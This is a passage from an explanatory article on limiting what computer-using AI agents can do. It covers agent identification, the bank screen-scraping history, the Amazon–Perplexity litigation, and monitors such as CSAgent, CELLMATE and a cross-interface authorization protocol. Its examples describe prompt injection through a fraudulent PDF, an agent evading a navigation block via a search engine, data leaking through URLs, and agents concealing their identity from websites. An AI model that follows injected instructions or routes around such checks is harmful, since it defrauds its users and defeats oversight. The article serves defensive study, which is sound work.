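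The cookie identifies the clerk and the signature identifies the agent's platform, somewhat like the two names in a delegation token. The portal could log both and refuse any signed request to change bank details, but its developers would have to add both features. An agent running as an extension in the clerk's browser would also need a way to sign its own requests but not the clerk's.

The signature proves less than a delegation token does. South explains that it shows a website that a responsible platform is behind the traffic, while other mechanisms handle fine-grained permission to use private data. It does not prove that the clerk asked for the work. Signing is also voluntary. An agent that leaves out the signature looks like the clerk again, so a website cannot use Web Bot Auth to catch agents whose makers prefer to hide them. South also worries that Web Bot Auth could produce a two-tier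 web, with anonymous agents shut out.

### How banks stopped sharing passwords

Budgeting apps had the same problem with banks from around 2000. A customer gave the app an online banking password, and the app logged in and copied balances from the web pages, a practice called screen scraping. To the bank, the app's activity looked like the customer's. The app could access everything the password gave access to, and the customer could revoke that access only by changing the password.

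Banks objected to this, partly for security and partly because some of the apps competed with them. In Germany, the banks' standard terms stopped customers from entering their PINs on the sites of independent payment services. The German competition authority ruled in 2016 that the restriction broke competition law.

The European Union addressed both concerns in its second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015. The directive gave licensed firms the right to access a customer's payment account with the customer's consent, and banks could not require a contract with the firm first. In return, technical rules that applied from September 2019 required each firm to identify itself to the bank with a certificate. Banks could offer an API or let identified firms use the customer's web interface. If a bank's API failed, the rules generally let firms use the web interface instead, provided that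 they identified themselves in addition to using the customer's login and kept a log of the data they accessed.

The change let banks distinguish an app from its customer and block one without the other, but it was slow and expensive. Banks had to build and maintain APIs, which varied in quality, and firms had to obtain licences. The right of access covered payment accounts but not most savings, mortgages or pensions, so an app that had read everything on the customer's screen could lose part of its service. In November 2025, EU legislators provisionally agreed on a replacement law that relies more heavily on dedicated APIs.

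The United States left most of this to private agreements. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share data through an interface that does not accept the customer's own login. Banks sued, the bureau reopened the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court barred its enforcement while the bureau reconsidered it. A bank that can identify an app can also charge for access, and JPMorgan Chase meanwhile reached agreements under which data companies pay to use its API.

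### Amazon and Perplexity

Online shops and AI companies are now having a similar argument. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. The assistant sends screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step.

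Much of the dispute is about whether the assistant should identify itself. Browsers send a short label called a user-agent string with each request, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the assistant. Writing for Amazon in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba (2025) said Perplexity had persistently refused to operate transparently. Amazon sued in November 2025 and compared Perplexity's conduct to trespass with code instead of a lockpick (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying. It also argued, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

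Amazon can't apply separate rules to an agent it can't recognise. But the label would have let Amazon block the assistant completely, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to leave it out. A cryptographic signature would be harder to fake than a user-agent string, but Perplexity would have the same reason not to use one.

In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, finding strong evidence that the company had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The appeals court put the order on hold and then cancelled it on 4 August. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026) sets out the court's reasoning and the arguments it heard.

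Perplexity argued that its computers had never accessed Amazon's, because Amazon's pages went to the customer's computer and only screenshots went on to Perplexity. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, and said that the software had no intent apart from the customer's instructions. Amazon replied that the assistant navigated the shop autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions were Perplexity's. Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court had held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook told it to stop.

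Smith found that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, meaning a person or a company. Perplexity received screenshots and sent back instructions, which did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. Because the statute is mainly criminal, the court resolved any ambiguity against liability. Smith also feared that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

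This comes close to treating the agent's access as the user's own, as the portal does when it accepts the clerk's cookie. But Smith limited the decision to access under the hacking statute and its Californian equivalent, on the facts then before the court. The decision leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, or could be liable if it exercised more control over the assistant. It also does not affect Amazon's power to regulate access through its customer terms of service.

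Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the August ruling stands.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, just after blocking Meta's assistant, Muse. Customers who used Muse on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. This is the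 vault arrangement, and it does not address Amazon's complaint about identification.

The law required European banks to admit apps that identified themselves. The August ruling places no such duty on Amazon, so Amazon may turn away an agent that identifies itself. If another firm runs the supplier portal, that firm could also turn away the invoice agent. Before giving the agent any login, the company should check whether the portal's terms allow automated use, because if the agent breaches them, the company could lose the account it uses to pay its suppliers.

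## Limiting what clicks and keystrokes may do

A company that can't change how the portal treats the agent can still try to control the agent on its own machine. Every action passes through the agent harness, so a program there could check each action and refuse some of them. Writing rules that the program can apply is hard, because the company wants to forbid changes to bank details but the program handles only clicks and keystrokes.

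### The semantic gap

Security researchers use the term semantic gap for the mismatch between a rule about what an action means and the low-level events that a program can check. Meng and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that lets an agent click only at screen position (246, 1023). The rule makes no sense, because what lies at that position depends on the website, its current state and the screen's resolution. The same click in an email program may open a message or delete one.

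The company could try several rules to keep the invoice agent away from bank details, and each would fail in its own way.

| Rule | Problem |
|---|---|
| Never click at (246, 1023), where the bank details page has its "Save" button | The invoice form may have a button in the same place, and resizing the window moves both |
| Never click a button labelled "Save" | The agent needs that button for invoices, and pressing Enter may save the bank details without a click |
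| Never type the address of the bank details page | The agent can get there through a link or the portal's search box |

Meng and colleagues wanted to block an attack in which text on GitHub sent an agent to the user's Hacker News account. They considered barring the agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, but in preliminary experiments it got around this by searching for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. They conclude that nobody can list and block every sequence of actions that leads to a given page.

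The screen can also change after a click is approved but before it happens. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists window layout, passing notifications and hidden application state among the things that change what a click means. A checking program might approve a click on "Cancel" just before a pop-up puts a different button under the pointer. Attackers can cause such changes deliberately.

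### Allow lists

An allow list names the websites and programs in which an agent may act. It avoids much of the semantic gap, because a checking program can usually identify the site or window a click will land in without determining what the button does. It would also have caught the agent that used DuckDuckGo, as long as the program checked which site the agent had reached rather than how it got there.

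Products differ in what they let agents access by default. Microsoft's documentation for the preview of screen operation in Copilot Studio says that an agent can use any website or application unless its maker turns on access control and lists the permitted ones. *Computer-using agents in Microsoft Copilot Studio are now generally available* (Lazrek, 2026) announced the full release on 13 May. Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes a stricter default in a preview of the Edge browser, where the agent could use only a curated list of sites until the user approved others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises organisations using its Chrome extension to start with a restrictive allow list and expand it as they become comfortable with the extension's behaviour.

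The Copilot Studio list blocks an agent from acting on an unlisted site but not from opening one. In Microsoft's example, the list contains only microsoft.com and the Edge browser. The agent can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but any attempt to interact with Bing fails.

Opening a page can do harm by itself, because the agent will read any prompt injection the page contains. A web address can also carry data, so injected text might tell the invoice agent to open an attacker's address with a supplier's account number added to the end. The attacker's server would receive the number as soon as the page loaded. Chrome guards against this by restricting addresses written by the model to known, public ones (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Microsoft recommends using Edge's policy settings to confine the agent's machine to trusted sites. A company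 that relies on the Copilot Studio list should probably do both.

Chrome also builds a new list for each task. In Parker's design, a gating function that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant and sorts them into sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also click and type. For the invoice agent, the clerk's webmail could be read-only and the portal writable. The agent could then collect invoices from the inbox but couldn't send an email. The first version tracked only the writable sites. The design narrows the list, but a language model judges whether a new site is relevant, so it's harder to be certain which sites will be on it.

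Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes a different kind of limit, for desktop programs. The user approves each program for the current session, and the program's type determines what Claude may do in it. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms but not operate them, can click but not type in terminals and code editors, and has full control of everything else. Terminals are a rare case where a rule about keystrokes makes sense, because text typed into them is usually a command. The rule would not help with the portal, because it could not distinguish typing an invoice amount from typing a new account number.

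### Inside a permitted application

The invoice agent needs the supplier portal on its allow list, but the list cannot let it enter invoices while blocking it from changing bank accounts, because both happen on the same site. Copilot Studio's entries cover every page of a website. A product that accepted entries for single pages could separate tasks that are on different pages, but many web applications show several forms at one address.

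An allow list containing only GitHub would have stopped the theft of the email address from Hacker News. It would not stop the fraudulent supplier's PDF, which contains instructions to make a change inside the portal. Trusted sites can also contain an attacker's text, such as that GitHub issue or a product review on Amazon.

In *Future Mode Part 2*, a piece of Google's marketing for businesses, Berschadski (2026) suggests a task close to the clerk's, in which a finance team lets a browser agent log in to several billing platforms, then retrieve and reconcile the invoices. Berschadski assures companies that an employee's agent won't be authorized to access or export any data that the employee isn't. The invoice agent already had that limit in the clerk's session, but the limit didn't protect the bank details.

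### How CSAgent gives a click a name

To control an agent inside an application, the checking program has to determine which operation a click will trigger. CSAgent, a system built by Gong and colleagues, does this by analysing the application's code. That code includes event handlers, which run when someone presses a particular button or fills in a particular field. Two "Save" buttons that look identical may have different handlers, one that saves an invoice and another that saves a bank account.

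Most of the work happens while developers build or update the application. A language model reads the source code, finds the event handlers and notes the identifier of the screen element attached to each. A conventional analysis tool then traces the other functions each handler calls, which shows what using that element will do. The model uses this information to sort the functions into three classes. Normal functions are harmless and always allowed. Dangerous functions, such as resetting the system, need special handling, such as the user's confirmation. Conditional functions are safe in some circumstances and harmful in others, so they need policies.

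A conditional function gets a separate policy for each intent, or purpose a user might have for it. One of Gong and colleagues' examples is deleting a file. If the user asked to clear out temporary files, the file must be in a temporary directory and old enough. If the user asked to delete a particular file, the request must mention it explicitly and the file must not be critical to the system. The model predicts the intents and drafts the rules, and developers can review and correct the policy file before shipping it with the application.

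For a function *f* and an intent *i*, the check is simple to state:

**allow(*f*, *i*) if and only if every rule in *P*(*f*, *i*) holds**

Here *P*(*f*, *i*) is the policy for that function and intent. Each rule compares a current value, such as the amount the agent has typed, with a constant or with another value, such as an amount in the user's request. A policy file for the supplier portal might include these entries:

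| Function behind the click | User's intent | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Save invoice | Enter an approved invoice | The supplier and amount match the manager's approval |
| Save bank details | Update a supplier's account | The clerk's request names the supplier and gives the new account number |

While the agent works, a separate service on the machine enforces the policies. The clerk's instruction goes to both the agent and a second model inside the service, which picks the matching intents from the fixed list and extracts details such as amounts. Before each click, the harness requests permission from the service. The service captures the structured list of elements on the screen, finds the element at the agent's chosen coordinates and uses its identifier to look up the function. It then retrieves the policy and checks the rules. If a rule fails, the service can prompt the user to decide or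 give the agent a hint for continuing another way.

If the agent follows the PDF's small print and clicks "Save" on the bank details page, the service identifies the function as saving bank details. The clerk asked the agent only to enter approved invoices, which matches no intent listed for that function, so the service stops the click. The small print can't change this because the service takes the intent only from the clerk's instruction.

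The check in the first row of the table could also catch an error that the API gateway missed. If the service can look up the manager's approval, it will refuse an invoice for €1,840 when the manager approved €1,480.

### What the tests measured

Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, one for each way an agent can control a computer. They report that, on average, it blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, added 6.83% to the time taken and reduced the agent's ability to complete its tasks by 9.33%, though individual results varied considerably.

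| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Attacks that got through | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Typed commands | 0.11% | Under 5% |
| AgentDojo | API calls | 1.97% | 48.46% |
| AndroidWorld | Phone screen | 1.21% | Under 5% |

The 99.36% comes from a geometric mean of the three attack rates, which gives a lot of weight to the very low rate for typed commands. An ordinary average would put the share of blocked attacks at about 98.9%. The gap is larger for the 6.83% delay, because AgentDojo's delay alone would push an ordinary average of the three delays above 16%.

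AndroidWorld is the relevant row for a screen-operating agent, and CSAgent did well on it. But only AgentDojo used actual prompt injections, which succeeded 47.18% of the time against an unprotected agent. For AndroidWorld, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that didn't fit them and counted how many CSAgent allowed. This tests whether CSAgent can recognise an action that is out of place, such as changing bank details during a request to enter invoices, but not whether it can stop an attacker who knows the policies and looks for a harmful action they allow.

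Gong and colleagues attribute the attacks that CSAgent missed on AndroidWorld and AgentBench to incomplete policies, and report that it blocked every attack after one round of policy revision. This is encouraging for developers who plan to maintain their policies. If the revision was based on the same test cases, though, the result is weak evidence of how the new policies would handle different ones.

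The loss of utility on AndroidWorld was also under 5%. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 53.75% to 35.48%. Many of the tasks relied on information from emails or web pages, which the researchers had marked as untrusted, so CSAgent blocked the actions that depended on it. The researchers also ended a task at the first failed check, whereas in normal use a person could approve the action and let the agent continue.

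The invoice agent works through a screen, but in this respect it is more like the AgentDojo tasks, because everything it types comes from a supplier's document. Marking those documents as untrusted might make the service stop the agent at every invoice, while marking them as trusted would let a supplier inflate an amount and have the agent enter it. The company could avoid this choice by having the service compare each entry with the manager's approval, but only if the service can read the approvals.

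### Policies written at run time

Other researchers have a model write the policy when the user assigns a task. This is appealing because the permissions an agent needs depend on the task, and a developer writing policies in advance could hardly know its details. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, to say that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and should have no access to anything else in GitLab or the browser session.

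Gong and colleagues reject this approach because models write policies unreliably and because writing them during a task adds delay and cost. They asked a model to write policies several times for the same functions in AgentDojo's applications, with its randomness setting at zero. The policies' average similarity was only about 0.76, with 0.91 for structure and 0.60 for meaning. Two clerks who gave their agents the same task could therefore get different limits, and nobody could review either set in advance.

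They also built a comparison agent that generated and checked a policy before each action. On AndroidWorld, it let through 5.09% of the mismatched actions, compared with 1.21% for CSAgent, and was considerably slower.

The similarity figure is limited evidence, because two policies can differ and both be safe, and it doesn't measure how many of the policies would have allowed something harmful. CSAgent's policies also come from a model, which would presumably produce somewhat different policies if developers ran it repeatedly. CSAgent's advantage is that developers can keep one set of policies, correct it and give it to everyone. They can also use a slower, more capable model, since they run it once per version of the application rather than once per task.

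CSAgent still depends on a model at run time to work out the user's intent. Gong and colleagues argue that choosing from a short fixed list is easier for the model than writing rules, and that a wrong choice will usually fail a check, which blocks the action. This seems right for the invoice agent, since a policy for updating bank details would require an account number that the clerk never gave. The argument is less reassuring for functions whose policies have only loose rules. CSAgent will also interrupt the user for any task the developers didn't foresee, even a harmless one.

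### Trusted applications and missing source code

CSAgent's protection depends on the application being trustworthy. Assuming this is partly reasonable for the portal, because the company already trusts it with payments. But the service also has to trust the information the portal provides about its screen. If a page lets outsiders add elements, or reuses one identifier for several buttons, the service may look up the wrong function. Gong and colleagues, who used Android apps for their screen tests, say their method can be applied to websites, but acknowledge that the web is more fragmented and has more problems with untrusted content, which limits what access control can do there.

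The analysis also requires the application's source code, which Gong and colleagues call a potential hurdle to adoption. This may prevent the company from using CSAgent. If another firm runs the portal, the company can't see the code and has to wait for that firm to supply a policy file. The old desktop programs that lack an API pose a similar problem, because their makers may have stopped maintaining them or gone out of business. CSAgent therefore works best on software whose developers still maintain it and are willing to supply a policy file.

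Even with the code, a policy on one button doesn't cover other ways of making the same change. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a guarded dialog box for granting access to a code repository, where a typed command can grant the same access without passing the guard. The portal might likewise have a bulk upload that overwrites suppliers' bank accounts from a spreadsheet. CSAgent's analyser should find the upload button, since it has an event handler too, but the analyser wouldn't cover a script that the agent wrote and ran outside the application.

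Zhu and Wang propose that whoever deploys the agent list every route to each protected effect. Their system approves one route at a time, so an agent can't get permission through the dialog box and use it on the command line. The system checks again when the change becomes permanent, which would also deal with a screen that changed after the first check. Their reference version covers 12 kinds of effect across five interfaces, or 60 routes. The system behaved as specified in all 168 tests of the final check. But its guarantees cover only the listed routes, and it can't discover any that the deployer left out.

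### Whether screen agents suit fine-grained control

Christodorescu and colleagues are pessimistic about this line of work. They accept that researchers have found flexible ways to control agents whose tools have well-defined meanings, such as "send email". But they write that agents that operate computers, browsers and phones "are not amenable to such system designs". Rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, and rules written at a much higher level may be too abstract for a program to enforce.

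For phones, CSAgent is a fairly good counterexample to Christodorescu and colleagues' objection that clicks lack a well-defined meaning. It finds the function behind each click and applies a rule to that function, with little delay and few misses on AndroidWorld. The objection holds up better for websites and closed desktop software, where only the developer can do this analysis. Fernandes, who also worked on CELLMATE, favours checking the web requests that clicks produce, which doesn't require the site's source code.

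Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that someone has to decide what the policies should be, and that an agent's user may have no security expertise. CSAgent leaves this to application developers, with help from a model. The AndroidWorld applications averaged about 150 policies each, so a company whose agents used 20 similar programs would depend on about 3,000 policies, most of them drafted by a model. For the supplier portal, a developer willing to write and maintain a policy file could protect the bank details more simply by adding a role that permits only entering invoices.

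## Checking the requests underneath the interface

The company can also check the requests that the agent's clicks produce, instead of the clicks themselves. When someone clicks "Save" in the portal, the browser sends an HTTP request to the portal's server, and the record changes only after the request arrives. A request to change a supplier's bank account is the same whether the agent clicked a button, pressed Enter or reached the page through a search box. Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE to check an agent's requests at this point, where the semantic gap is much smaller.

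One of their examples comes from GitLab. To add an SSH key to a user's account, the browser sends a POST request, the type normally used to submit data, to an address ending in "user_settings/ssh_keys". An SSH key lets its holder reach the user's code without a password, so an attacker has good reason to make an agent add one. Whatever the page looks like, this request always adds an SSH key, and a program can recognise it from its type and address.

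The portal's own gateway can also read these requests, but it can't distinguish the agent's requests from the clerk's because both carry the clerk's cookie. CELLMATE runs as a Chrome extension and applies its rules to the browser session that the agent controls, so the clerk can work in a different session without restriction. If they shared a session, the agent's limits would also apply to the clerk.

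### The agent sitemap

CELLMATE needs a list of what each request means. Meng and colleagues call this list an agent sitemap, after the files in which websites list their pages for search engines. Each entry contains a pattern for recognising a request and a name for the action the request performs. It can also specify where to find values a rule might need, such as an amount. Some values appear only on the page. For instance, CELLMATE reads Amazon's cart total from the checkout page and keeps it until the browser sends the order.

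Part of a sitemap for the supplier portal might look like this, with an asterisk standing for any supplier or payment number:

| Request | Action | Values to extract |
|---|---|---|
| POST /invoices | CreateInvoice | Supplier and amount |
| POST /suppliers/\*/bank-account | ChangeBankDetails | Supplier |
| POST /payments/\*/approve | ApprovePayment | Payment number |
| GET /suppliers/export | ExportSuppliers | None |

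Meng and colleagues expect each website's developers to write its sitemap and publish it at a standard address, and they compare the effort to writing API documentation. For their tests, they wrote GitLab's sitemap by hand. It covers 51 operations, which they found using the part of GitLab's open-source code that links each request to the function that handles it.

If another firm runs the portal, the company can't see the code, but it could probably still draft a sitemap by performing each operation once and recording the browser's requests. The draft would miss any operation that nobody tried.

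### Turning the clerk's instruction into a policy

Developers or administrators write a library of policies in advance, using the action names in the sitemap. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition. This one would suit the invoice agent:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | create_invoice_limit |
| Action | CreateInvoice |
| Effect | Allow under a condition |
| Condition | amount ≤ maxAmount, and invoices created so far < maxCount |
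| Description | Create up to maxCount invoices of at most maxAmount each |

CELLMATE gets the amount from the request and can count the earlier invoices itself. Meng and colleagues added counters because an agent allowed to check out a cart under $50 could otherwise check out two carts at $49 each.

The two limits come from the clerk's instruction. Suppose the clerk writes, "On the supplier portal, enter the 40 invoices approved this morning, none of them over €5,000." A language model first predicts which websites the task requires. For each website, it then selects the smallest set of policies that would let the agent finish and fills in the numbers. Here it should select a policy for viewing the invoice pages and create_invoice_limit, with a maxAmount of 5,000 and a maxCount of 40.

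The model receives only the clerk's instruction and the policy descriptions, so the small print in a supplier's PDF can't affect which policies it selects. CELLMATE then shows the clerk the selected policies and numbers in a dialog box. Once confirmed, they stay fixed until the clerk changes them. An instruction that doesn't identify a website gets no permissions.

### One request allowed and one refused

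The agent fills in the form for supplier 4471 and clicks "Save". It then follows the small print in the fraudulent PDF, opens the supplier's page, types the new account number and clicks "Save" again. CELLMATE holds each request in the browser while it looks up the action and the policy.

| Step | Entering the invoice | Changing the bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Request | POST /invoices, amount 1,840 | POST /suppliers/4471/bank-account |
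| Action | CreateInvoice | ChangeBankDetails |
| Selected policy | create_invoice_limit | None |
| Check | 1,840 is under 5,000, and the agent has created 12 of 40 invoices | No selected policy permits the action |
| Result | The browser sends the request | CELLMATE blocks the request |

The portal never receives the request to change the bank account, which it would have accepted.

The same policy would let the agent enter €1,840 for an invoice that the manager approved at €1,480, since both amounts are under the limit. The clerk could give the agent one invoice at a time and state its exact amount, and a stricter policy could then require the agent's entry to match it. But the clerk would then be typing much of what the agent is supposed to type.

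### CELLMATE's test results

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and software-development websites. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly the right policies in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of website. They did less well when they also had to extract a value such as a spending limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro got everything right on 81% of the 32 shopping tasks that required this, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 97%. These models are about a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

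Adding an unnecessary policy is a more serious mistake than leaving out a necessary one. A missing policy only stops the agent, but an unnecessary one gives an attacker more actions to exploit. For example, when asked to add a sofa under $300 to a wishlist, one model selected a policy for adding items to the shopping cart. The clerk should be able to catch unnecessary policies by reading the confirmation dialog.

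For the attack tests, Meng and colleagues used the GitLab part of WASP, a set of prompt injection tests for web agents. WASP's own attacks were fairly weak, succeeding less than 17% of the time against the most vulnerable model when the researchers replicated them. So they assumed that the attacker had already taken over the agent, and wrote 12 scripts that went straight to the harmful actions, such as stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker's SSH key. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue. CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

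This is good evidence that the enforcement works, because it doesn't depend on how easily a model is fooled. However, every script needed an action that the policy did not permit. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit tests, in which the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing or harassing comments. A user who asks the agent to post a comment has permitted commenting, and CELLMATE does not check the comment's content.

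The checks add little delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE and 14.94 seconds, or 7.25% longer, with CELLMATE and a sitemap of 100 entries. With 300 entries, the visits took 15% longer than without CELLMATE. An agent spends most of its time waiting for its model to respond, so the clerk would hardly notice the delay.

### Requests CELLMATE can't check

CELLMATE depends on websites publishing sitemaps, and websites have been slow to publish similar files. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score* reported in April 2026 that two types of machine-readable file, API catalogues and "server cards" for agent tools, appeared on fewer than 15 of 200,000 leading websites. Meng and colleagues are more hopeful because developers already maintain comparable files for search engines and browser security. But an incomplete sitemap gives only partial protection.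 If the portal's sitemap omits the bulk upload of bank details, the agent can use that upload as freely as before.

Some websites also exchange data over WebSockets, connections that stay open and carry messages in each application's own format. CELLMATE doesn't check these messages or desktop software, which runs outside the browser. It also assumes the agent can't open local files, change browser settings or use the browser's developer tools.

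The Chrome extension is a compromise. Another extension could interfere with its checks, so an administrator would have to control which extensions the agent's browser can install. Building the checks into the browser would be safer but would need the browser maker's help. A network filter would be hard to bypass, but it would be too coarse and might block the clerk's traffic along with the agent's.

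### Covering every route to a change

Besides the form and the bulk upload, the portal might accept a change of bank account through its API, a command-line program for administrators, or a tool server. A tool server offers named operations to agents, usually under the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Zhu and Wang designed their cross-interface protocol, published in October 2026, to check requests on all of these routes.

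Under the protocol, whoever runs the system first lists the places where changes become permanent, such as the portal's database, then works backwards to find every entry point from which an agent could reach them. This produces a map of routes, all of which should pass through a common checkpoint. To verify this, a program deletes the checkpoint from the map and looks for any entry point that still leads to the database. If it finds one, that route bypasses the checkpoint, and the program rejects the map.

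Each route then needs a translator that turns its actions into a common description of their effect. The description has ten fields, and the translator rejects any action that leaves one out. For the invoice, the fields might be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Principal | invoice-agent |
| Operation | Create invoice |
| Resource | Supplier 4471's invoices |
| Recipient | Supplier 4471 |
| Fields | Invoice number and date |
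| Quantity | €1,840 |
| Purpose | Enter an approved invoice |
| Data class | Internal |
| State key | Supplier 4471's record |
| Sink | The payments database |

A web form, an API request and an upload script would all produce this description, so the company can write one rule that gives the same decision for all three.

If the rule allows the effect, the system issues a ticket, which is a record of what it approved. The ticket is valid for only one route, because two routes to the same effect may behave differently. For example, the web form might save an invoice as awaiting approval, while the bulk upload marks it as approved by default. If the agent gets a ticket for the form and tries to use it for the upload, the system cancels the ticket and the agent must request a new one.

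### Changes between the check and the action

A time-of-check to time-of-use problem occurs when something changes between the approval of an action and the action itself. CELLMATE avoids the on-screen kind, such as a pop-up that appears under the agent's pointer, because it checks the request the browser sends.

Values that CELLMATE reads from the page can still be out of date. If an agent raises the quantity of an item and checks out before the page shows the new total, CELLMATE may compare the old total with the spending limit. Amazon prevents this by disabling the checkout button until the total updates. On websites without this safeguard, Meng and colleagues slow the agent down so that the effects of one action appear before the next begins.

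Zhu and Wang instead repeat the whole check when the change is made. The ticket includes the version number of every record it depends on, which they call a snapshot of the relevant state. Suppose the agent gets a ticket to enter an invoice for supplier 4471, and another clerk edits the supplier's record two seconds later. When the invoice reaches the database, the version numbers no longer match, so the system refuses it and the agent has to apply again based on the updated record. The second check also covers the time limit on the agent's permission and everything the agent has done since it got the ticket.

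After a successful change, the database issues a receipt that records its state before and after. Without a valid receipt, the system reports the outcome as indeterminate, even if the change may have gone through. If the portal saves an invoice but its reply gets lost, an agent that assumes failure may enter the invoice again through another route, and the supplier gets paid twice. To prevent this, every ticket for the same piece of work carries the same identifier, which the database accepts only once.

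These safeguards require access to the application as well as the agent, because the final check belongs beside the database and each screen form must be linked to its translator. A company that maintains its own desktop software could install both, and so protect programs that CELLMATE can't. If another firm runs the portal, the company would have to persuade that firm to install them.

### Testing the reference model

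Zhu and Wang's reference model has 60 routes, covering 12 families of effects. They ran each of 1,732 scenarios in two versions of the software and recorded one trace per run, for a total of 3,464.

| Scenario | Traces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | 960 | Committed |
| Forbidden action | 960 | Denied |
| Forbidden action tried through another interface | 768 | Denied |
| Ticket used on the wrong route | 192 | Committed after renewed preparation |
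| State changed after approval | 192 | Denied |
| Interface missing from the inventory | 192 | Denied |
| Harmful combination of permitted actions | 200 | Denied |

In total, the system committed 960 actions, denied 2,312, and committed 192 after the agent prepared them again for the correct route. Every outcome matched what the researchers had specified in advance.

Zhu and Wang fed the software prepared descriptions of actions instead of running agents on live applications, so their tests show that it follows its design but not how it would fare against attackers. The code and traces are private, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

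The researchers also compared the full protocol with simpler versions. A guard on the screen alone handled 576 of the 1,732 scenarios correctly. One policy shared by all interfaces handled 1,440, but it failed on the switched tickets, the changed states and the harmful combinations. These scores depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers wrote, but they suggest that a shared policy provides much of the benefit. A company could start with a shared policy and add tickets and second checks for its most sensitive operations.

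The protocol's guarantees cover only declared routes. The software rejected 24 inventories that Zhu and Wang had deliberately damaged, including five with a hidden path around the checkpoint, but those five inventories listed the hidden path. If nobody at the company remembers the administrators' command-line program, the inventory will omit it, and an agent that finds the program can change bank accounts without going through the checkpoint.

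### Harm from permitted steps

Checking actions one by one also misses harm that builds up over several actions. The invoice agent may need to view suppliers' records, and the company might let it message suppliers about missing invoice numbers. A fraudulent PDF could then include an instruction to send supplier 4471 a competitor's bank details "for reconciliation". If the agent obeyed, CELLMATE would check the viewing and the message separately and allow both, because it doesn't track where the contents of a request came from.

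*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* considers a similar case, in which an agent reads a sensitive file and then sends an email. It concludes that a check must take earlier steps into account, which is difficult because no single place in the system has all the information. A check close to the model has more context about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the application, where often the only information available is whose credential the agent is using. OpenAI recommends reviewing an agent's abilities in combination before deployment, and treats access to sensitive data plus the ability to send messages outside the company as a way for that data to be disclosed.

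In Zhu and Wang's protocol, when an agent reads a confidential document, the system attaches a label to the reference the agent gets back. If the agent later uses that reference in a message to an outsider, the system counts this as disclosure, a further effect that needs its own permission. The label stays attached when the agent switches interfaces, so the agent can't avoid it by reading through the screen and sending through a tool server. In the 200 traces of harmful combinations, the system permitted the read and refused the message.

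The rule is much weaker for an agent that works from screenshots, because the agent can read an account number on one page and type it into another without using any labelled reference. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that screenshots, the clipboard and shared files would need separate tracking. A cruder but more reliable rule would block all messages to outsiders for the rest of the session once the agent has opened a confidential record. The invoice agent could then no longer ask suppliers about missing numbers, and the clerk would have to write those messages.

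Actions that are each permitted can also add up to harm. Under the policy for the 40 invoices, the agent could enter 40 false ones at €5,000 each, for a total of €200,000. A cap on the running total or a separate approval for payments would help. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems.

The steps may even belong to different agents. Suppose the invoice agent writes notes to a shared folder, and a marketing agent reads that folder and emails customers. Neither can both read suppliers' records and write to outsiders, but together they can. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs before deployment. The company arranges its systems in a tree, with departments as branches, and measures how far apart two actions are:

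**d(*a*, *b*) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)**

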